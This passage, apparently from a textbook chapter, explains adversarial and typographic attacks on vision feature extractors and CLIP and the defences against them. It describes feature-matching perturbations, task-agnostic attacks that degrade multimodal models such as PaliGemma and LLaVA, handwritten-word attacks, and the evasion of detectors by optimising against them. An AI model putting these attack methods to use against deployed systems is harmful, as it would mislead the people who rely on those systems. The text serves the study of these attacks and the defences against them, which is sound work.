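The old head's weights were unsound only for the balanced test. Landbirds outnumbered waterbirds 62 to 1 in the training images with land backgrounds, so counting a forest as evidence of a landbird improves overall accuracy on images with that mix. The new head is worse by that standard, averaging 94.2% against the old head's 98.1%. Whether the old weights are a mistake depends on whether the birds to be classified keep to their usual backgrounds.

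Good features can still encode the background. Deep feature reweighting doesn't change the extractor, so the feature vector still includes information about the forest, and only the new head ignores it. If another team trains its own head on the same frozen extractor, using pictures where forests are correlated with landbirds, the old errors will return.

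## Adversarial images aimed at the features

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a model err. It can be too faint for a person to see. The attacker chooses the direction in which the features move, whereas errors caused by fog or forests are accidental.

Attackers usually work within a pixel budget. A photograph stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by at most 8. Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n colour values, and every weight is either w or −w. If the changes of 8 have random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about 8w√n. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up, and the score moves by 8wn, which is √n times as far. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, that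 is about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength would move it.

Real networks show the same contrast, although they aren't weighted sums of pixels. For *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues trained a classification head on a small version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The classifier correctly identified 96.3% of clean pictures, 94.5% after heavy blur and 95.8% after JPEG compression. It identified none correctly after an adversarial perturbation that changed the colour values by about 2.5 steps out of 255 (root mean square).

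### Changing the answer or changing the features

Most attacks make a small change to the picture, chosen to raise a wrong logit above the right one in the output of one particular head. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) points out that such attacks leave it unclear what happens to the features inside the network. An attacker can instead ignore the head and choose the change by its effect on the features.

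The first section's toy network shows the difference. The cat's features are (2, 1), the weights are w_cat = (1, 0) and w_dog = (0, 1.5), and there are no biases. Suppose a typical dog has the features (0.5, 2), and the same extractor also feeds a second head, an image search that returns the stored picture with the nearest features.

| Attack on the cat picture | Features | Cat logit | Dog logit | Classifier | Image search |
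|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.50 | cat | cat |
| On the classifier's answer | (1.83, 1.25) | 1.83 | 1.88 | dog | cat |
| On the features | (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 3.00 | dog | dog |

The attack on the classifier's answer moves the features by only 0.3, just enough to change that answer. The features are still much closer to the stored cat's than to the stored dog's, so the image search still works. The attack on the features moves them all the way to the dog's, so both the classifier and the image search fail.

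Both attacks change the features, but they differ in how far the features must move and whether the attacker needs to know the task head.

### One picture with another picture's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that attacks on the features work on real networks. They took a source picture, such as a car, and an unrelated guide picture, such as a dog. They then looked for a picture I that solves

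minimise ‖f(I) − f(I_guide)‖², with no colour value more than δ away from the source

where f is the extractor up to some chosen layer. The objective contains no class labels. With δ at 10 out of 255, people could not make out the guide in the result.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early eight-layer deep network, and matched features at its last layer before the head. On average, the distance to the guide's features fell to 12% of its original value. In a test with 100 random pairs of pictures, the network assigned the altered picture to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's class. Other networks assigned it to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

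Replacing the head can't do much about this. Let d be the difference between the altered picture's features and the guide's. For any linear head, the gap between the logits for classes a and b changes by (w_a − w_b)·d from one picture to the other, which can't be larger than the length of w_a − w_b times the length of d. In the toy network, the length of w_a − w_b is 1.80. If an attack brings the cat's features within 0.1 of the dog's, the gap of 2.5 in favour of "dog" can change by at most 0.18. A head could separate the two pictures only with very large weights, which would also make it sensitive to other small changes.

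The altered pictures' features also look normal. Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered picture with those of its guide. In CaffeNet, all three matched in 71% of cases, and at least two matched in 95%. Attacks on the label instead produced features that are rare among natural pictures from the predicted class, and they kept more of the source picture's active features. CANARY, the error score from the section on fading, is based on features that are unusual for the predicted class, so it would probably miss a successful feature attack.

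Earlier layers offer a better chance of detection. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the features at different depths, those from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers the guide. A monitor could check whether the early and late features agree. But an attacker who knows about the monitor can optimise the image against it too, and detection has a poor record. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, mentions that Carlini and Wagner overcame ten defences.

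The attack also works on untrained networks. Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights and reduced the distance to 26%, or to 12% with random weights that preserve lengths and angles. They suggest that the weakness may come partly from the network's architecture. The linear effect described at the start of this section doesn't fully explain it, because when they replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source picture, the distance fell no lower than 80%.

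The attack often failed on low-resolution pictures and handwritten digits unless the changes were visible. It also often failed at the last feature layer of a CaffeNet fine-tuned on photographic styles.

### One extractor, many failed tasks

Attacks on features matter more now than in 2016 because many systems share a few public extractors. Anyone can download DINOv2 and compute a perturbation against it without knowing which task head a company has attached to it.

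Pulfer and colleagues tested this with a simpler objective than matching a guide. Their attack pushes the features of the altered picture away from those of the original, in any direction. The separation is the angle between the two feature vectors after subtracting the average vector of a set of training pictures. Without this subtraction, the large common component that some extractors give all pictures would keep the angle small. They compared this attack with conventional ones designed for a particular head. The table gives results for the small DINOv2 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and correct regions.

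| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the class token's features | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the classification head's answer | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation head's answer | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on patch features did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task, although it used neither task's head. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one head's output have limited effect on other tasks. The segmentation attack fits that conclusion, since it left classification at 40.6%, but the classification attack fits it much less well, since it reduced segmentation to 19.8%. On the next larger DINOv2 model, the classification attack reduced segmentation quality from 80.8% to 14.1%, so an attack on a single head's output can evidently disturb the shared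 features badly.

Performance fell on other tasks too. In image search on photographs of Oxford buildings, average precision on the easy set fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the small DINOv2 and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest. CLIP's accuracy at naming objects from captions fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

They also attacked PaliGemma, a multimodal language model, using only its image extractor, SigLIP. They didn't have to run the language model, which is by far the larger part of PaliGemma. The score for agreement with human captions dropped from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions.

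The feature attack did almost as much damage on average as the attacks designed for a task, across 18 extractors with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights. But a perturbation computed for one extractor usually had little effect on another. Pulfer and colleagues found some transfer between extractors from the same family, but no clear pattern.

Fine-tuning that changes enough of the weights affects how well the attack works. Perturbations computed on three public extractors were tested on fine-tuned copies. LoRA, one fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights and adds small trainable corrections to them. The table gives accuracy under attack on ten easy ImageNet classes.

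| Extractor | Original (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which is popular because it takes little compute, gives almost no protection against perturbations computed on the public version of the model. Full fine-tuning protected the copies from these perturbations, but an attacker who obtained a fine-tuned copy could compute new ones on it.

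Pulfer and colleagues also say that resizing or flipping the picture can defeat their attack, which limits its use outside the laboratory. A perturbation on a physical object has to work through a camera, in changing light and at a range of distances. Two well-known attacks achieved this with visible changes. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that made classifiers output "toaster" when it lay next to another object. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on stop signs, which made a classifier label them as speed limit signs. Both attacks targeted the outputs of classifiers that are now old, so they are poor evidence of how easily a printed object could disrupt a current shared extractor.

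### Are the perturbations meaningful?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these perturbations are real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people can't see, rather than meaningless patterns that trigger a flaw in the network.

They use "feature" for any number computed from a picture, whether or not an extractor outputs it. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of

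y · f(x)

is above zero, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every picture. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is a non-robust feature.

For example, suppose every dog photograph in a dataset contains a faint stripe pattern that lightens or darkens each pixel by one brightness step, and every cat photograph contains the same pattern with light and dark reversed. The pattern identifies the class perfectly, but it is easy to reverse, because changing each pixel by two steps turns the dog's pattern into the cat's. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using the pattern, because the training loss depends only on getting the answers right.

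To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For every training picture, choose another class and add a small perturbation that makes this classifier give that class as its answer.
3. Relabel the picture with the chosen class. A dog that the classifier now takes for a cat gets the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
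4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on clean pictures with correct labels.

They chose the other class in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule that, for example, turns all dogs into horses. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on clean reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
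| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, a network that learned to recognise the visible objects would call every clean dog a horse and get everything wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. So the 43.7% must come from the perturbations, which contained patterns that also occur in clean pictures of the labelled class. The 63.3% supports this slightly less cleanly, because a perturbation can also add a little visible evidence of the labelled class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh that attributes a small amount of accuracy to this effect.

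*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises the objection that the second network may just have copied the first, since the first produced all the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying weights. It could only be picking up features that the first network used, which is what they claim.

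### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations carry no such evidence. He searched for perturbations that fool one chosen ResNet-18 but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. They fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary perturbations do. On a newly trained network, they produced the intended wrong class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

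He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. The table shows how the new network classified clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Perturbations in the training set | Correct class (%) | Class given by the relabelling rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Fooling one network only | 2.5 | 75.9 |

With the second kind, the new network learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names, as a person would have. Even with ordinary perturbations, the visible objects had more influence than the perturbations. When the pixel budget was measured differently, the perturbations had more influence, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The strength of the effect Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the details of the attack.

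Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. After a ResNet-18 had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the errors caused the weakness.

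Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed, replying that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations use real features. Their thesis is that a network will stay vulnerable, even with its flaws removed, as long as useful non-robust features remain. They also took the result as support for this thesis, since the perturbations that failed to fool other networks were the same ones that networks learned nothing useful from.

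In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is by attacking one network and observing the effect on four others of the same design. They divided the change in the four networks' average output by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if to a different object, and a score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network. They call the second kind adversarial bugs. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

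| Pixel budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

On the ordinary network, most of the weakest successful perturbations were bugs, while almost none of those at 8/255 were. Exploiting a network's peculiarities apparently takes smaller changes than reversing a predictive pattern, but when large enough changes are allowed, the usual attacks mostly reverse predictive patterns.

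Bugs, the perturbations made to fool only one network, are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary perturbations still produced the wrong class 95.1% of the time. Bugs did not, and 85.7% of those images returned to their original class.

The score assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If one network found a predictive pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and they tested only two convolutional networks on small pictures. The random-weight CaffeNet had learned no predictive patterns and was still easy to attack, so matching another picture's features may not need either of the two mechanisms in dispute.

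Non-robust features resemble the forests behind the landbirds, because both are in the picture, predict the class, and are passed on by the extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues could collect images of birds on mismatched backgrounds and train a new head on them, but people can't do the same for non-robust features because they can't see the patterns they would need to sort the photographs by.

### Repairing the extractor and keeping the heads

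Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures by constructing pictures that contained only what an already robust network responds to. Ordinary training on these pictures gave a fairly robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the protection weak. Their new network classified 42.2% of pictures correctly at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the robust network that had supplied the features reached 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, and argue that a dataset alone can't determine which features a network will learn.

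The robust network came from adversarial training, the standard defence. Each training step finds a perturbation that increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed picture. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues found that manipulating the resulting network's features took a perturbation about four times as large. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.1% to 87.8%.

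Adversarial training normally needs a specific task, but a shared extractor serves many. TeCoA, an earlier method for CLIP, trained the extractor to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly, which distorted the features that other tasks depend on. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this. The training protected only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes. It also used only the direction of the feature vector, so the vector's length could drift, and language models connected to CLIP use the length too.

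Their own method, FARE, uses no labels and no head. Let f_old be the original extractor and f the new one, which starts as a copy. For each picture x, the loss is

max over allowed perturbed pictures x′ of ‖f(x′) − f_old(x)‖²

so the new extractor has to give every slightly altered version of a picture the features that the old one gave the original. The unaltered picture is one of the allowed versions, which means that the loss also keeps the features of clean pictures in place. A head that worked with the old extractor should then work with the new one, without any retraining.

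Schlarmann and colleagues prove a limit on how much a shift in image features can change the caption similarities CLIP uses to name objects. If features of length L move by a distance s, their cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most 2s/L. For example, a shift of 0.5 in features of length 10 changes the similarity by at most 0.1. Whether a change of 0.1 can make CLIP pick a different caption depends on how close the similarities of the two best captions are.

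The training took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. They then put the new extractor into LLaVA, another multimodal language model, and changed nothing else. The table averages its scores on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. The number after each method is the pixel budget during training, in steps out of 255.

| Extractor in LLaVA | Clean pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
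|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA in every column when the two use the same training budget, but it still loses 5 points on clean pictures at the smaller budget and 11 at the larger one. At the larger budget, LLaVA lost 8% of its score on general questions about pictures but 26% on questions that require reading text in them, where the score fell from 37.1 to 27.6. An extractor probably loses fine detail when it learns to ignore small changes.

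The repaired system still scores much lower under attack than on clean pictures, at 26.3 against 65.0. Schlarmann and colleagues claim that their extractor makes stealthy attacks on users impossible, but they mean only attacks that make the model output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a link to a website. These attacks work on LLaVA with the original CLIP. In their tests, the extractors trained at 4/255 blocked every such attack that used imperceptible perturbations, but those trained at 2/255 let some through. An attacker could still make the answers worse.

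These tests used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Sabour and colleagues allowed changes of 10/255 and Pulfer and colleagues up to 8/255, so the results don't show how well FARE would resist their attacks. Pulfer and colleagues recommend adversarial training as a defence, but none of the 18 extractors they compared had been trained this way.

### Damage between the extractor and the head

In split computing, a device such as a camera runs the first part of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. The features can then be corrupted even when the picture is fine and the extractor has processed it correctly.

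Where the network is cut determines how much data the device has to send. ResNet-50's final feature vector is far smaller than the picture. Its early feature maps contain about 800,000 numbers, so a device that runs only the first layers has to send more data than the picture contains, unless it compresses the maps.

A single flipped bit in transmission can change the answer. In the standard 32-bit format for decimal numbers, only one of the bits that encode the number 2 is a 1. If that bit flips, the 2 becomes 0. The toy network's features for the cat then arrive as (0, 1) instead of (2, 1), which gives a cat logit of 0 and a dog logit of 1.5, and the server returns "dog". Flipping the last bit instead would change the 2 by less than a millionth. Losing part of the message has a similar effect to turning the 2 into 0 if the server fills the gap with zeros.

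A checksum, a short number that the device computes from the features and sends along with them, catches nearly all accidental damage. It doesn't reliably detect tampering, because an attacker who changes the features can compute a new checksum. To detect tampering, the device needs to sign the message with a secret key.

An attacker who can alter the features on the connection has a much easier job than one who can alter only pixels. They can replace the cat's features with those of any dog photograph, without keeping to a pixel budget or searching for a suitable picture. FARE doesn't protect against this attack, because it trains the extractor to resist changes to its input, and the attacker changes the extractor's output.

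If the device keeps the picture, an engineer can check whether the features were corrupted on the way to the server by running the extractor on the picture again and comparing the result with what the server received. A difference larger than rounding error suggests that the connection is at fault, so retraining the extractor or the head would not fix the problem.

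## Written words and camera traces in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two feature extractors, an image encoder and a text encoder, that produce embeddings of the same length. Neither has a fixed list of classes, so a user can check an image for any object that has a name. But CLIP also learned to recognize written words, and it can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

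### How CLIP names an object

CLIP learned from pictures with captions. Each training step takes N pairs and compares every picture with every caption. If picture i has the embedding u_i and the captions have the embeddings v_1 to v_N, all of length one, the loss for that picture is

−ln [exp(s u_i·v_i) / (exp(s u_i·v_1) + … + exp(s u_i·v_N))]

where s is a trained multiplier. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the N captions as the classes and the picture's own caption as the right answer. A second loss does the same for each caption, with the pictures as the classes. Training therefore brings matching pairs closer together and moves other pairs apart.

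To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and computes its embedding. The answer is the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. The sentence embeddings together form the head, and researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody trains a head on labelled pictures.

Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. A network that can read will match more of these pictures to their captions, which is probably why CLIP learned to read. But the caption "an iPod" has only one embedding, and training moves both pictures of iPods and pictures of the word "iPod" towards it.

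For example, suppose embeddings have three entries. The caption for "apple" is (1, 0, 0), the caption for "iPod" is (0, 1, 0), and the third entry holds everything else in the picture. The paper label adds (0, 3, 0) to the image's embedding.

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (3, 1, 4) | 0.59 | 0.20 | apple |
| Apple with label | (3, 4, 4) | 0.47 | 0.62 | iPod |

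The evidence for the apple is still 3, but the label has raised the evidence for an iPod from 1 to 4. Any label that adds more than 2 to the evidence for an iPod changes the answer.

Goh and colleagues (2021) described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of the individual features, or neurons, inside CLIP. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that forcing it to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes another example, the apple with the handwritten "iPod" label. In a third, the word "iPod" appeared eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's models multiply cosine similarities by about 100, so a gap of only about 0.06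 between the two similarities produces those probabilities.

Such typographic attacks need no computation, unlike the perturbations in the last section. The attacker only has to write a word.

### Handwritten notes on real objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The set covers 660 objects and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the note's colour.

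Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. The table gives some of the results, including those for multimodal language models, which received the same choice as a question.

| Model | Word painted over (%) | Handwritten word (%) |
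|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's own CLIP models were among the worst. The one in the table chose the written word about two times in three.

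Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of ViT-B/16 that one team had trained on different collections of captioned pictures. A copy trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7% with the handwritten words. A copy trained on pictures that the team had selected with OpenAI's CLIP, keeping those that best matched their captions, scored 71.2%. Such a filter probably favours pictures that contain the words of their captions, so a model trained on them is more likely to rely on text.

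Models that cut the picture into smaller patches also tended to do worse, perhaps because they can read smaller writing. Larger notes caused more errors. The number of weights in a CLIP-type model made no noticeable difference.

Most earlier test sets used words that researchers had added by computer. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this shortcut by typing the same words onto the painted-over notes, and concluded that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones. On average, the two led to the same result for about 85% of the photographs. But typed words lowered accuracy by 36 points, compared with 26 for handwritten words, so they overstate the harm somewhat.

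### The same extractor with a different reader

Every LLaVA model in these tests uses the OpenAI extractor from the table's first row. That extractor identified 33.9% of the objects correctly with CLIP's caption head and 84.9% with the largest LLaVA language model. Its features must therefore contain enough information to identify most of these objects, and much of the error comes from how the caption head uses them. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA receives a vector for each patch while the caption head receives one embedding for the whole picture.

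Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The 90-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-weight version of LLaVA. A better extractor may not be enough either. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's extractor with one that scored better on their photographs, while keeping the language model and training the same. They found no clear gain in robustness, and general performance fell.

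The newest model in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. The best models of that time still made some of these errors, but the results can't show whether the models of late 2026 do.

### Attention heads that carry the written word

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located where written words enter CLIP's features. They printed a wrong class name on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to predict the object and another to predict the printed word. The probes used only the class token, the vector that becomes the image's embedding. The object probes' accuracy rose gradually across the layers. The word probes' accuracy was low in the first half of the network, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

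Information about the word can reach the class token only through attention heads. These are parts of a transformer layer that mix information between vectors, and they have nothing to do with task heads. To find the ones that read, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed a score for each attention head:

T = (class token's attention to patches with text) / (class token's attention to all patches)

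They then averaged over the photographs. Most attention heads showed no preference for text, but a few in the second half of the network had very high scores. The repair switches some of these off:

1. Rank all attention heads by T, and start with the highest.
2. Set the attention head's contribution to the class token to zero. Leave its effect on the patch vectors unchanged.
3. Keep it off if accuracy on the photographs with printed words improves. Otherwise switch it back on.
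4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by one point, or when ten attention heads in a row have not helped.

The table gives accuracy on photographs that contain printed words and were not used in this selection. The last column gives accuracy with a simpler repair, in which a text detector finds the words and a program blurs them before CLIP receives the picture.

| Extractor | Attention heads switched off | Original (%) | Switched off (%) | Text blurred (%) |
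|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

ViT-B correctly classified 74.4% of the photographs when they had no printed words, so switching off eight attention heads restored 20 of the 27 percentage points of accuracy lost because of the words. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

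A further experiment supports the claim that these attention heads cause the errors. An attention head transfers nothing from the patches when it directs the class token's attention back to the class token itself. Hufe and colleagues found that the printed words had less effect when they forced more of the attention onto the class token, and more effect when they forced more of it onto the patches.

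The repair makes CLIP much worse at reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidates, ViT-B's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Blurring the text works better than the repair in all five models, although it requires running a text detector on every picture. Because the repair protects only the class token, the written word can still reach a system like LLaVA through the patch vectors.

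Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around the repair, arguing that an attacker can't compute gradients through written text. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever works, so the reported figures may overstate robustness.

Words in an image can also mislead medical models. WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, scored 84.1% on one set of melanoma images but 62.1% when the images contained misleading words. Switching off some attention heads raised the second score to 81.4%.

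Changing only the head helps too. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains one token that goes before the class name in the text encoder's input. This changes the caption embeddings but leaves the image features unchanged. Hufe and colleagues compared the two methods on ViT-L with three sets of real photographs of sticky notes.

| Test photographs | Original (%) | Defense-Prefix (%) | Attention heads off (%) |
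|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| 180 by Materzyńska and colleagues | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| 110 in PAINT | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |

Better captions can therefore correct some of the errors without changes to the image encoder. The extractor and the head both contribute to the errors, as they did with birds on misleading backgrounds.

### Traces of the camera and the file

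CLIP's features also contain information that people can't see in the picture. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 frozen extractors. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some without labels (such as DINOv2), and some on pictures with text (such as CLIP and SigLIP).

They first processed photographs in different ways and trained a linear probe to identify the processing. Probes on the best image-text extractors identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Extractors trained without labels generally retained the least of this information.

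Identifying the camera is harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe might identify a phone photo by its subject, such as a plate of food. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 90% of each photograph, after checking that this made the objects almost impossible to recognise. Using only the remaining border, probes on most of the image-text extractors could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets.

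Ramos and colleagues also tested whether this information affects recognition. They classified each test photograph by the training photographs most similar to it, and varied which training photographs had been processed the same way as the test photograph. The table shows one of their examples, which uses a single picture and one of the most affected image-text extractors. "Same" means the same JPEG compression as the test photograph.

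| Photographs of the right class | Photographs of other classes | Right class among the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 4 of 10 |
| same | different | 8 of 10 |
| different | same | 2 of 10 |

Compression had the largest effect on accuracy overall, followed by sharpening and resizing. Image-text extractors were again the most sensitive. But when Ramos and colleagues assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. The trace seriously reduces accuracy when it coincides with the wrong class, which makes it a spurious feature like the forests behind the landbirds.

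To test for camera traces, researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, each extractor had to find the other photograph of the same object or scene. Every extractor did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. One extractor's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

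For example, suppose the squared distance between two pictures is the squared difference in content plus the squared difference in camera traces, and that pictures from different cameras differ by 0.5 in camera traces. The correct photograph comes from a different camera than the query and differs from it by 0.3 in content, so its squared distance is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. A wrong photograph that differs by 0.5 in content has a squared distance of only 0.25 if it comes from the query's camera, so the search returns it. If it comes from the other camera, its squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and the search returns the correct photograph.

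Ramos and colleagues suspect that the difference between extractors comes from training. Unlike CLIP's training, methods that learn without labels usually distort the colours and shapes of their training pictures heavily, which makes camera traces less useful. When they trained an image-text model with such distortions, its features contained less information about these traces. They don't claim to have settled the cause, since retraining the large models would be too expensive and the training data are often private.

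### Removing a direction from the embedding

If an unwanted concept adds the same vector to every embedding, an engineer can try to remove it after the extractor has run. Let v be a vector of length one in the direction of the concept. The edited embedding is

h − (v·h)v

which has no component left along v. In the apple example, v is (0, 1, 0), and the edit turns (3, 4, 4) into (3, 0, 4). The answer is "apple" again. But a photograph of a real iPod with the embedding (1, 5, 4) becomes (1, 0, 4), and the answer for that also changes to "apple". The direction carried the object as well as the word.

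In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) call this kind of harm collateral damage and measure it by editing the embeddings of pictures that don't contain the unwanted concept. They removed concepts from the final embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 and passed the results to a small trained classifier. The concepts included the backgrounds in Waterbirds and artificial changes to ImageNet photographs. They had each ImageNet photograph with and without the artificial change, so they could check whether the edited embeddings gave the same accuracy as the unaltered photographs.

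The methods differ in how they find v. The simplest subtracts the average embedding of pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. Another trains a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups and uses its weights as v. The support vector machine detected concepts better, and its directions for different concepts overlapped less. Removing those directions still caused collateral damage, often more than methods based on sparse autoencoders did. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that a direction's accuracy as a detector poorly predicts the effects of removing it.

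The reason is partly geometric. Suppose one feature measures text plus glare and another measures glare alone, so text adds (1, 0) and glare adds (1, 1). The best text detector subtracts the second feature from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1) and detects text perfectly whatever the glare. But removing this direction changes the text's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so part of it remains and now looks like glare.

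### Sparse autoencoders

An extractor probably represents more concepts than it has features, so a single feature often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained on the features h of a frozen extractor. It computes a much longer list

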